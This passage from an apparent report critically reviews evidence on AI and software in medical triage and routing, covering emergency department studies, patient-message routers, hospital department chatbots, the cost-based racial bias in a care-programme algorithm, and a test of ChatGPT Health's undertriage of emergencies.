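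The first of these is in the last row of the table, where the shares of high-risk patients are 10% and 20%. Boğa writes that the risk groups followed one standard definition, based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, whichever triage method the nurse used. Randomised groups of 6,000 should then have had nearly equal shares, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, or the triage method affected the classification. In both cases the comparison of deaths is unreliable, and statistical adjustment may not fix it.

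The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. Yet its "poor" group consists of 2,404 patients with severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate intervention. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, which may be a wording error but makes that outcome impossible to interpret.

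Reviewers checked 300 charts per method for triage errors, but the error table covers 6,000 patients per method, as if every chart had been checked. The satisfaction scores are also odd. They ranged from 8 to 10 for Infermedica, 7 to 9 for the ESI, and 6 to 8 for the Manchester system. The spread in each group is almost exactly what would result if equal numbers of patients had chosen each of three scores, which rarely happens in real surveys of thousands of people.

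It isn't clear that this was a trial. Boğa calls the study both randomised and observational. He describes drawing patients from all eligible visits during the study period, but nurses would have needed each patient's assignment on arrival. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived consent on the grounds that nobody received an intervention beyond standard care. The hospital's standard was a three-colour system, which was not one of the three methods tested.

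Boğa himself advises caution about cause and effect. The study is not usable evidence for or against Infermedica without the patient-level data and a clear account of how patients were assigned.

### Nurses and software predicting admission

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, tested whether a machine learning model or nurses could better predict, at triage, which patients the hospital would admit. They trained the model on 1.8 million past visits to the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. For two months in 2024, triage nurses recorded their predictions for 46,912 visits, and the researchers compared the nurses' and the model's predictions with the actual admissions.

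Nurses correctly predicted whether patients would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and the model did so 85.4% of the time. The published rates imply that about 80% of patients went home, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right almost as often as the nurses. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients correctly identified, is more informative. It was 64.8% for nurses and 70.8% for the model. For every 1,000 visits, the model correctly predicted about 12 more admissions than the nurses and made roughly 26 fewer false predictions of admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy.

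This is good evidence that the model predicts admission better than nurses do, but it doesn't show that the model would be better at triage. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* points out that the ESI exists mainly to prioritise care, not to predict where patients will go afterwards. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may be home by evening, while someone with an infected leg ulcer may need a week in hospital but can safely wait an hour. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, the model is meant to give staff advance notice, which could reduce the time admitted patients spend in the emergency department waiting for a bed. The prediction suits that purpose well, but a hospital that used it to set urgency levels would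 need new evidence.

### Bed or chair at the Mayo Clinic

Software can also influence where a patient receives care without running at the triage desk. At the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Arizona, doctors see some waiting patients in a separate area without giving them a bed, a practice called vertical processing. They used to pick these patients by judgement. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that 72% of patients first seen this way later needed a bed.

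The researchers trained a model on 49,350 visits to predict who would need a bed, then put its predictions into a queueing model of the department. A wrong prediction can waste a short visit in a chair on a patient who needs a bed, or hold a bed for a patient who could have been treated in a chair. The best cut-off therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how crowded the department is. The researchers reduced the result to a rule that staff could follow on paper. Patients at levels 4 and 5 had priority for a chair, as did level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department was full, anyone in the waiting room could have a chair.

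Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues tested the rule in early 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*). They compared 5,522 patients from the five weeks before staff training with 5,493 from the five weeks after. The average stay fell from 259 minutes to 248, and adjusted estimates of the time saved ranged from 7.5 to 11.9 minutes.

Staff followed only part of the rule. The share of level 4 patients seen in chairs rose from 18% to 60%, but only 21 (9%) of the level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints were seen there. Another 163 level 3 patients with other complaints were also seen in chairs, presumably when the department was full. So the trial mostly tested a policy of seeing people with minor problems in chairs, which a department could adopt without machine learning.

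The chairs were used by 479 more patients than before. If the rule alone saved 11 minutes per patient across the whole department, the total saving equals about two hours for each extra patient in a chair. This is possible because each free bed also helps someone else, but it is a large effect for the number of people who moved. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026) presents the work as a field trial, but the study had no control group, and Hodgson and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have worked differently because they knew about it.

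Returns to the department within 72 hours did not increase, nor did returns that ended in admission. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because twenty more patients returning and being admitted would have raised that rate by less than 0.4 percentage points, which a study of this size could not distinguish from chance.

### Language models at the triage desk

A general language model can assign an urgency level directly from the nurse's note, without training on a hospital's outcomes. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early test at the University of California, San Francisco, on the records of 251,000 visits. In more recent tests, researchers have used fewer patients but checked the answers more carefully.

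Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested the model DeepSeek-V3 on 236 cases from a Hong Kong hospital. Two senior nurses assigned a level to each case using only the information available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. Given only instructions, the model matched the nurses' level in 54% of cases and overtriaged 29%. A second version first retrieved relevant passages from Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 other visits. It matched the nurses in 80% of cases and overtriaged 13%. Undertriage was rare, with four cases in the first version and three in the second. Hong and colleagues' review also found that generative AI tends to overtriage.

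The retrieved cases and the test cases came from the same hospital, so some of the improvement may come from copying that hospital's habits. Another hospital would have to build its own collection of cases and repeat the test.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. In about 1,500 children, ChatGPT 4o assigned the same urgency level as a physician in 76% of cases, compared with 53% for nurses and 47% for Grok 3. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures are of limited use to a hospital choosing a model today.

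Tests on written notes also leave out one part of the nurse's job, deciding what to ask. If nobody asks our patient about leg swelling, the answer won't be in the note, and the model can't take it into account. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark built from emergency department records, instead tests triage through conversation and keeps everything recorded after triage out of the dialogue.

### Emergency calls and crisis lines

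An emergency dispatcher has even less information than a triage nurse, and must decide from a phone call which ambulance to send and which caller can wait. Software can analyse the call as it happens and suggest a priority. Trial results so far give little reason to assume that this helps. In a Danish randomised trial, alerts about possible cardiac arrest did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of it. The EU's AI Act puts the ranking of emergency calls in the same high-risk category as emergency patient triage.

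Crisis lines face the same problem when more people contact them than counsellors can answer. Crisis Text Line, a US service, uses software to rank people by the content of their first messages, so those who seem most at risk of suicide reach a counsellor first.

As on a radiology worklist, moving one person up makes others wait longer. But unlike a scan, which stays in the queue until somebody reads it, a person in distress may give up. Each person who leaves shortens the queue, so the average wait can improve because people at the bottom have gone. To check whether its ranking is safe, a service should count how many people in each risk group leave before anyone answers, although it will rarely find out how urgent their need was.

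### Which level was correct?

Even when a patient stays and hospital staff record everything, researchers disagree about which urgency level she should have had. Three standards are common: the level experts agree on after reading the triage notes, the number of resources the patient used, and what happened to her later. The table applies each standard to the woman with chest tightness, whose symptoms at the desk are the same whatever their cause.

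| Standard | If she has a strained muscle | If she has a clot and needs intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading of the triage notes | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Resources used | Level 3, for blood tests and a scan | Level 3 or higher |
| Later outcome | Low urgency | High urgency |

According to the experts, level 2 was right in both cases and level 3 was wrong. Judged by outcome, however, a nurse who chose level 2 overtriaged the patient with the strained muscle, and level 3 looks right for that patient by the resource count.

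Published accuracy figures depend on this choice. In written test cases with a set answer, nurses in Taiwan, Brazil and Switzerland chose the right level 56% to 60% of the time, according to *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients*. In the large Californian study, which used the care patients received as the standard, the error rates imply that nurses were right in about 68% of visits. The patients also differed, so the gap doesn't mean that Californian nurses are better.

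Each standard has a weakness. Expert agreement is limited by what experts can see in a note, and software that makes the same mistakes as the experts scores well. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study in Riyadh, has a further problem because a consultant reviewed only the cases in which ChatGPT and the triage physician disagreed. If both gave a patient with a heart attack too low a level, the case counted as agreement and nobody checked it.

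Resource counts partly measure the habits of the doctors. A cautious doctor orders more tests, which makes the same patient look more urgent.

Outcomes seem more objective than experts' urgency levels, and they are what patients care about. Wong used them as a second check on 226 of the Hong Kong cases. The model with retrieval had given an urgent level to 124 of the 130 patients whose illness proved serious, compared with 117 for the nurses who originally saw them. That is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital and a difference of seven patients. One standard is not enough, because the model undertriaged three cases according to the experts' levels but had failed to mark six serious illnesses as urgent.

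But triage changes outcomes. If a nurse gives our patient level 2 and a doctor treats her clot within the hour, she may never need intensive care, and she will look less urgent in the record than the nurse thought she was. A recommender trained on thousands of such records can learn to give similar patients a lower level because earlier ones did well after being seen quickly.

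## Routing messages, referrals and places in care programmes

A medical assistant had to choose an inbox for the message from the woman with chest tightness before anyone assigned it an urgency level. Clinics want software to help route messages because messages take up so much of their day. According to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, portal messages to physicians rose to 157% above pre-pandemic levels. Some clinics use message pools, which are inboxes shared by several staff, but someone still has to read each message and judge its urgency.

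### From text to inbox

A message router uses the text of a message to estimate how likely it is to belong to each topic on a list, such as refills, test results or breathing problems. It may separately estimate how likely the message is to be urgent. Under the clinic's rules, these estimates determine which inbox receives the message, and each inbox has its own expected reply time. A duty nurse might answer within an hour, a pharmacist by the next day and the front desk within two days.

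Suppose the woman asks for more blood pressure tablets and adds that her chest has felt tight since she woke up, and a router gives her message a 60% probability of being a refill request, 35% of describing a heart or lung symptom, and 5% of being about something else. If the clinic sends each message to the inbox for its most likely topic, hers goes to the pharmacist. If the clinic checks urgency first and sends the duty nurse every message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent, she probably gets a call that morning. The message and the model are the same in both cases, so the different outcome comes from the clinic's rules.

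Clinics also have to decide for themselves how long staff may take to reply to messages in each inbox. *Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2023), which describes a message prioritiser that the University of California, Los Angeles built and deployed, notes there is no standard for acceptable response times or for what patients should report through the portal.

### Kaiser Permanente's routers

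Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses AI to route millions of messages. In Northern California, its programmers trained a model on about 20,000 messages that triage nurses and physicians had helped to label by topic and urgency, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research. They connected it to the medical records system in May 2022, and it sends the more urgent messages to doctors faster.

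Researchers then studied 4.7 million messages from April to August 2023. Fierce Healthcare reports that 31.9% of them, or about 1.5 million, never had to reach an individual physician's inbox, because a regional team of medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists and other doctors resolved them. This saves doctors a lot of time. But a closed message doesn't prove that the patient got the right help, since she may have written again or gone to an emergency department.

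Kaiser Permanente's medical group in Southern California introduced its own Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023. The tool flags high-acuity cases, such as a patient with chest pain, according to the Permanente Federation. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a study of more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. The tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% when patients marked the urgency themselves. The time to answer a high-acuity message fell from 22 hours to 5.

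The accuracy figure does not measure how many urgent messages the tool caught. The table shows two imaginary routers that each handle 1,000 messages, 20 of them urgent.

| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught, out of 20 | 19 | 2 |
| False alarms, out of 980 other messages | 189 | 172 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |

Kaiser Permanente's developers seem to have understood this problem, because they chose to accept more false alarms for high-acuity labels even though this lowered the tool's scores on conventional measures. This was sensible, but TechTarget gives no figure for sensitivity, so we cannot tell how well it worked.

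The drop from 22 hours to 5 would matter a great deal to a patient with chest pain, but the software may not account for all of it. The medical group also opened a central hub where clinicians answer messages, and extra staff would shorten reply times even without any sorting. If the study used the tool's own labels to identify high-acuity messages, the 5-hour figure would also leave out the urgent messages that the tool missed. Those messages wait longest in a sorted inbox, as unflagged scans do on a radiology worklist.

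Xi (2025), in *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management*, summarises a study by Anderson and colleagues with a similar result. Staff whose messages carried software labels gave a first response and finished the conversation sooner than staff whose messages had no labels. This study also measured speed, and a quick reply from the wrong person can still delay care.

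Kaiser Permanente has since started routing patients before they write to anyone. *Digital transformation with clinical alerts and personalized care systems* describes its Intelligent Navigator, which the Southern California group, with 4.9 million patients, deployed in October 2024. Lubell (2026) explains in *Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* that patients describe what they need in their own words, and the software raises an alert for high-acuity cases or recommends a type of care. A mistake at this stage could lead a patient to book an appointment for next week without any staff member seeing what she typed.

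### Ranking messages without an agreed scale

Emergency departments share a five-level urgency scale, though they can disagree about it. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) say they know of no accepted standard for urgency outside emergency medicine. They also note that clinicians with different specialties, experience and locations disagree about which messages are urgent. They therefore avoid absolute labels and instead train language models to decide which of two messages is more urgent, then use those comparisons to sort the inbox.

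An inbox of 30 messages contains 435 possible pairs. The software compares them all and ranks each message by the share of comparisons it wins. One of the researchers' models, UrgentReward, uses the Bradley–Terry method, which turns comparisons into scores. In its basic form, if message *a* has the score s_a and message *b* has the score s_b, then:

**Probability that *a* is more urgent than *b* = 1/(1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))**

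If a message about chest tightness scores 3 and one about a rash scores 1, the model gives an 88% probability that the chest tightness message is more urgent. Training adjusts the model so that messages with more urgent labels get higher scores. The other model, UrgentSFT, compares each pair twice, with the messages in opposite orders, because a language model's answer can depend on which message comes first.

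Small versions of the two models scored 16 and 15 points higher at sorting inboxes than untrained models of the same size. They were tested on PMR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,569 messages: 1,121 from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions, 388 from a US hospital's portal, and 60 that the study team wrote.

For the Reddit and hospital messages, the urgency labels come from the clinicians' replies, which a language model rated on a six-level scale. A message became level 1 if the clinician told the patient to go to an emergency department, and level 5 if the clinician suggested self-care. This is a clever way to label messages cheaply, but if a doctor wrongly told a patient with a clot to rest, the benchmark would label her message as one that can wait.

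The researchers also kept only messages about symptoms that had come on suddenly. Their benchmark therefore can't test whether a router would mistake a symptom for a refill request, because it contains no refill requests. Gatto and colleagues reason that clinicians eventually reach every message, perhaps within two or three business days, but that is too late for some patients. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top message needs an answer tonight, so a clinic would still need a cut-off for calling someone in.

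Real messages are private, so they are difficult to share for research. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) uses invented ones instead. A small language model wrote 3,000 messages and their labels, of which 2,799 were usable. Classifiers trained on these clearly beat the same language model given only instructions, which had a macro-F1 of 0.295 for urgency. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it across the categories, with 1 as a perfect score.) But the test messages were synthetic too, so the classifiers may have learned how that language model writes about urgency, which could differ a lot from how a frightened patient writes about it.

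### Where a clinical message gets lost

The woman's request for tablets shows how a symptom can end up under an administrative heading. A router that allows only one topic per message makes this more likely, because patients often raise several things at once. If every message that mentions a symptom goes to a nurse instead, the nurse's inbox fills with messages from people who mention a cold while asking for a certificate.

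A correct label is also useless if nobody is checking the inbox. A message can reach the right nurse's queue at six on a Friday evening and stay there until Monday. Digital Health reported that a patient in England died after a GP surgery took three days to respond to an email. Sorting software usually can't prevent these delays. The clinic needs someone to cover each inbox and a rule that moves unanswered messages elsewhere after a set time.

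A message can also lose its meaning when it arrives separately from an earlier one. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, gives an example in *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*. A patient with a worrying skin problem visited a general practice, which told the patient to fill in an online request. The request mentioned a history of skin cancer. A GP telephoned the patient and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected.

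While waiting for that appointment, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse. The request described signs of a more aggressive cancer but left out the history. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. Two weeks later, a GP suspected the aggressive cancer and made an urgent referral. The patient then needed complex surgery.

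People, not AI, chose the label in this case. An AI router that analysed only the second request would also have lacked the patient's history, but it might have responded to the new symptoms because its label would not have depended on an assumption that someone else was dealing with them. The local investigator told HSSIB that the causes included the tool's questions and how well it worked with other systems to show the patient's history. The hospital messages in PMR-Bench come with each patient's diagnoses and medicines, which would help with the missing history if the record is complete.

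By 2022, over 95% of general practices in England had an online consultation tool. HSSIB found that some tools passed requests directly into the patient's record, while staff at other practices copied and pasted them. Investigators saw several requests in the wrong patient's notes. Some tools included AI that gave advice on triage, but staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was, which made its errors harder for them to notice.

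The form's design affects what information a router receives. Free text lets patients explain what matters to them, but they may leave out something important. Structured questions collect more detail about one problem, but GPs told HSSIB that such forms can miss connections between several problems. GPs also knew of patients who gave inaccurate answers to get the outcome they wanted. A router that prioritises certain answers gives patients a reason to choose them, and patients who answer honestly then wait longer.

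### Choosing a hospital department

In countries such as the UK, a family doctor usually decides which specialist a patient sees. In China, patients can go straight to a hospital, where a nurse at the reception desk may direct them to a department. The woman with chest tightness could end up in cardiology, respiratory medicine, gastroenterology or orthopaedics, and each department would probably start with different tests.

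Staff fairly often send patients to the wrong specialty. *Risk factors for mis-triage between medical and surgical causes in emergency patients* found that 8% of emergency patients with abdominal pain were sent to medicine when they needed surgery, or the reverse. For patients with rare diseases, the first choice of specialty largely determines how efficiently they are diagnosed and treated, according to *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*.

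A language model can route a patient if it has the patient's description and a list of the hospital's departments. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) tests models this way. Hospitals can also train a dedicated model on their own records. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) used 395,790 records to do this in *Evolution of the "Internet Plus Health Care" Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. But a record of where a patient went doesn't prove that it was the right place.

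As with urgency levels, the choice of model matters. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 past patients at a Greek hospital and measured, among other outcomes, how accurately they referred patients to clinics. Performance varied substantially between models, and GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure.

Chinese researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots in this part of the hospital. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* describes a chatbot that the researchers developed using recordings from ten reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. A third of the 35,418 queries were about which department or specialty the patient needed. Others were about where to find a mask or how to take aspirin. In one of the department queries, a patient described sweating heavily the night before,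 with a pain at the back of the head that had since gone. That query is at least as much about urgency as about departments, and a program that only chose a department would leave the question of urgency unanswered.

Before the trial, the researchers compared the chatbot's answers with those of nurses. On department queries, the chatbot scored 4.29 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the nurses scored 3.83. Their safety scores were almost equal. When the researchers removed the chatbot's information about the hospital, its accuracy score on these queries fell to 2.02. Much of routing depends on local rules, such as which clinic takes influenza patients or the age at which children stop seeing a paediatrician.

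The trial randomised 2,185 people to a nurse alone or to the chatbot with a nurse who stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews the results:

| | Chatbot and nurse | Nurse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction score | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Patients had to repeat a question | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |

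Factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The uncertainty alert caught 34 of the 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers (a sensitivity of 85%). The other six reached patients without prompting a nurse to check them. The published analysis doesn't seem to account for differences between nurses or shifts, and only 20 nurses took part, so the differences in the table may be less certain than they look. The trial gives reasonable evidence that patients found the reception desk more pleasant, but it did not track whether they had gone to the right department.

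Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot with patients who were already waiting for a specialist. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

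Specialists also rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the control group's, 3.69 against 1.73. However, the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have done better. The trial supports giving specialists a patient's history before the consultation, but it is not evidence that a chatbot can choose the specialist, because the patients had already chosen their own.

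In a separate simulation in the same paper, the researchers trained a version of the chatbot on recordings of real primary care consultations, which were often hurried. This version performed worse, giving no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed and suggesting no tests in 39% of cases that needed them. A router trained on a hospital's past decisions could learn the hospital's shortcuts in the same way.

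Another Chinese study is described as a randomised trial but is too weak to support much. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of artificial intelligence throughout the triage outpatients*, gave the symptoms of 45 patients to both ChatGPT-3.5 and hospital staff, and five doctors judged how often the two agreed. Three doctors found complete agreement, and the other two found 96% and 93%. Even with no disagreements in 45 patients, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 6%, close to the error rate for staff in the abdominal pain study. As in the Riyadh triage study, measuring agreement also misses any mistakes that the staff and the software share.

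### Places in a care programme

The best-documented routing failure involved places in care programmes. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Places are limited, so many systems use software to pick the patients likely to need the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the product reaches 70 million US patients a year.

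The software used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It turned this prediction into a risk score without making a diagnosis. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified to be considered for the programme.

If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. The researchers checked the patients' health records and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more uncontrolled illness. They then simulated a fairer selection by swapping Black patients below the cut-off with healthier white patients above it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that this would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to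 46.5%.

The problem arose because the software predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on average on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two patients each have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, but one has struggled to get appointments and so has had fewer tests and treatments. Her predicted cost is lower, which may well be correct, so she gets a lower score and loses her place to someone no sicker than she is. Checking the software against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted costs accurately.

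A health system that wants to reduce avoidable hospital stays should predict those stays, or illness itself, rather than total spending. Many costs are not preventable, and a patient whose costs are low because they did not receive care may benefit more than most from a nurse who provides it. One could still defend cost as a target, since a programme that prevents expensive hospital stays can pay for itself and stay open.

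The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they changed the target to combine predicted health with predicted cost. This removed 84% of the bias, measured as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. They tested the change only on data, so the result does not show how many more Black patients entered a programme or whether their health improved.

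In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, telling the company to stop using it unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. The case has since become a standard teaching example. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes it. The case is also relevant to routers that nobody has accused of bias, because a message router trained on staff's past reply times, for instance, will learn which patients tended to wait longer.

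### Why routing errors stay hidden

Routing errors can be harder to detect than wrong diagnoses, which later evidence can contradict. If a radiologist reports clear lungs and a second scan shows an old clot, the hospital can compare the two and find the mistake. But if a router sends a message about chest tightness to the pharmacy, the record shows a refill request that someone closed the next day. Nothing in the record is false, and the pharmacy may even have met its target for replies.

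When an urgent message goes to the wrong inbox, the people who could recognise the error usually don't see it. The duty nurse soon notices false alarms among the messages she receives, but she never sees the urgent ones that went elsewhere. Staff complaints will therefore push a clinic to reduce false alarms, which tends to increase the number of missed patients. The patient knows how long she waited, but not that staff at another inbox would have answered sooner.

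Harm from a wrong label tends to appear outside the clinic that received the message. If a patient whose message was labelled low priority collapses two days later, the emergency department will record a clot in the lung and may never learn about the message. To find the connection, someone has to link the message, the label, the inbox and the later diagnosis. *Unseen Insights*, a study of messages to eye doctors, could not determine whether a message had led to an urgent visit, an appointment or a written reply, so it could not verify how urgent any of the messages had been. Researchers found the bias in the care programme only because they had both the scores and detailed health records for everyone, including the patients whom the software had passed over. A clinic can do something similar on a small scale by auditing its low-priority inboxes.

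Official incident counts are a poor measure of harm from online consultation tools. In October 2024 a British health minister, Stephen Kinnock, told Parliament that safety incidents related to the tools were "very rare", according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2024). HSSIB had also found few serious incidents in the national reporting system. But staff at the practices it visited described cases in which the tools had harmed or could have harmed patients, and acknowledged that they did not always report them. HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the risks, and NHS England responded that it was working to address the recommendation, according to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*.

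## Telling patients that care can wait

A misrouted message at least leaves a record at the clinic. If a woman with chest tightness goes back to bed on a chatbot's advice, her clinic doesn't know she was ill, so nobody there can correct the mistake. The company behind the chatbot has a record of the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened to her, so it can't find its mistakes by reading its logs.

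False reassurance means telling a patient that care is unnecessary or can wait when she needs it sooner. It is a kind of undertriage, but it can also convince the patient that she is fine, so she has no reason to ask again. A patient whose scan is low on a worklist, by contrast, is still worried and can ask why nobody has called.

Reassurance can take several forms.

| Form | What the woman might read |
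|---|---|
| Explicit advice | You don't need to see anyone about this today. |
| A low urgency category | Book an appointment with your doctor this week. |
| A calming tone | Chest tightness is common and usually harmless, but you can go to an emergency department if you are worried. |
| Silence about warning signs | This sounds like a strained muscle, so try heat and rest. |

The third reply mentions the emergency department, but most people would take it as permission to stay at home. The fourth could be right about the muscle and still be dangerous, because it leaves out the symptoms, such as breathlessness or a swollen leg, that should make her call an ambulance. Researchers can easily check a category against a doctor's opinion, but tone and omissions are harder to score, and most tests ignore them.

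### Symptom checkers

Online symptom checkers gave this kind of advice before chatbots did. They ask a series of questions, usually multiple-choice, and then recommend one of a few options, such as self-care, a family doctor or an emergency department. Certain answers, known as red flags, lead straight to the emergency recommendation.

The developers of one such program, babylon check, tested it on 102 written cases with actors playing the patients. Their paper, *Sorting out symptoms* (2016), reports that the program undertriaged none of the emergencies. That was a good result, but the company was testing its own product on tidy cases.

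*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the symptom checker of NHS 111, England's urgent care advice service, with ChatGPT and Gemini. Five of the cases were emergencies, including a clot in the lung, and the two chatbots sent all five to an emergency department. NHS 111 missed one, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse. This error is less worrying because the nurse could have corrected it. Both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the products.

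### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and two days later researchers began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results or examination findings added. Three doctors rated the urgency of the 60 resulting vignettes on a four-point scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

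The researchers then presented each vignette in 16 versions. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as lack of transport, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. In every prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

The table covers the 30 vignettes with only one correct level.

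| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Press reports have confused these numbers, partly because the paper's abstract puts 35% and 48% directly after the word "failures". TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* calls them failure rates, but they are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, as Pulse reports for the non-urgent cases. The failure rates are 65% and 52%.

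Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) makes a different mistake, reporting that the chatbot told 64.8% of people who were safe that they should seek immediate care. The chatbot actually sent none of the non-urgent cases to an emergency department, and it told most of those it overtriaged to arrange a visit to a doctor. The article also says ChatGPT Health has 40 million users a day, but that figure is for ChatGPT as a whole, as Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) makes clear.

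### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios: an asthma attack that an inhaler had not fully relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. After a referee asked about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each.

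| Responses that were too low | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both 17% and 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often it misses emergencies among real users. The contrast between the rows is more informative, as it shows that the chatbot recognised conditions that are dramatic from the start but did badly on one that was still getting worse.

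The chatbot's explanations show how it arrived at the lower urgency level. In the asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but also cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In some of the ketoacidosis responses, it diagnosed the condition correctly but called the patient's normal potassium and kidney results reassuring and gave the wrong advice on when to seek care. Test results also seem to have led it to lower the urgency in the wrong cases, although five errors in 16 are too few to be sure.

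Test results made ChatGPT Health much less likely to overtriage people who did not need care. It overtriaged in 95% of its responses to non-urgent cases without test results, compared with 34% with them. Most people at home have no recent blood test results to enter.

### When a friend plays it down

The most quoted figure after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in ChatGPT Health's recommendation when a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations, which differs from comparing how often it happens. This one applies only to the borderline vignettes, where the doctors had accepted two levels. In those, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without another person's opinion and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, or four times as often. The odds ratio is larger than four because odds exaggerate differences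 in proportions, and because the statistical model compares versions of the same vignette with one another.

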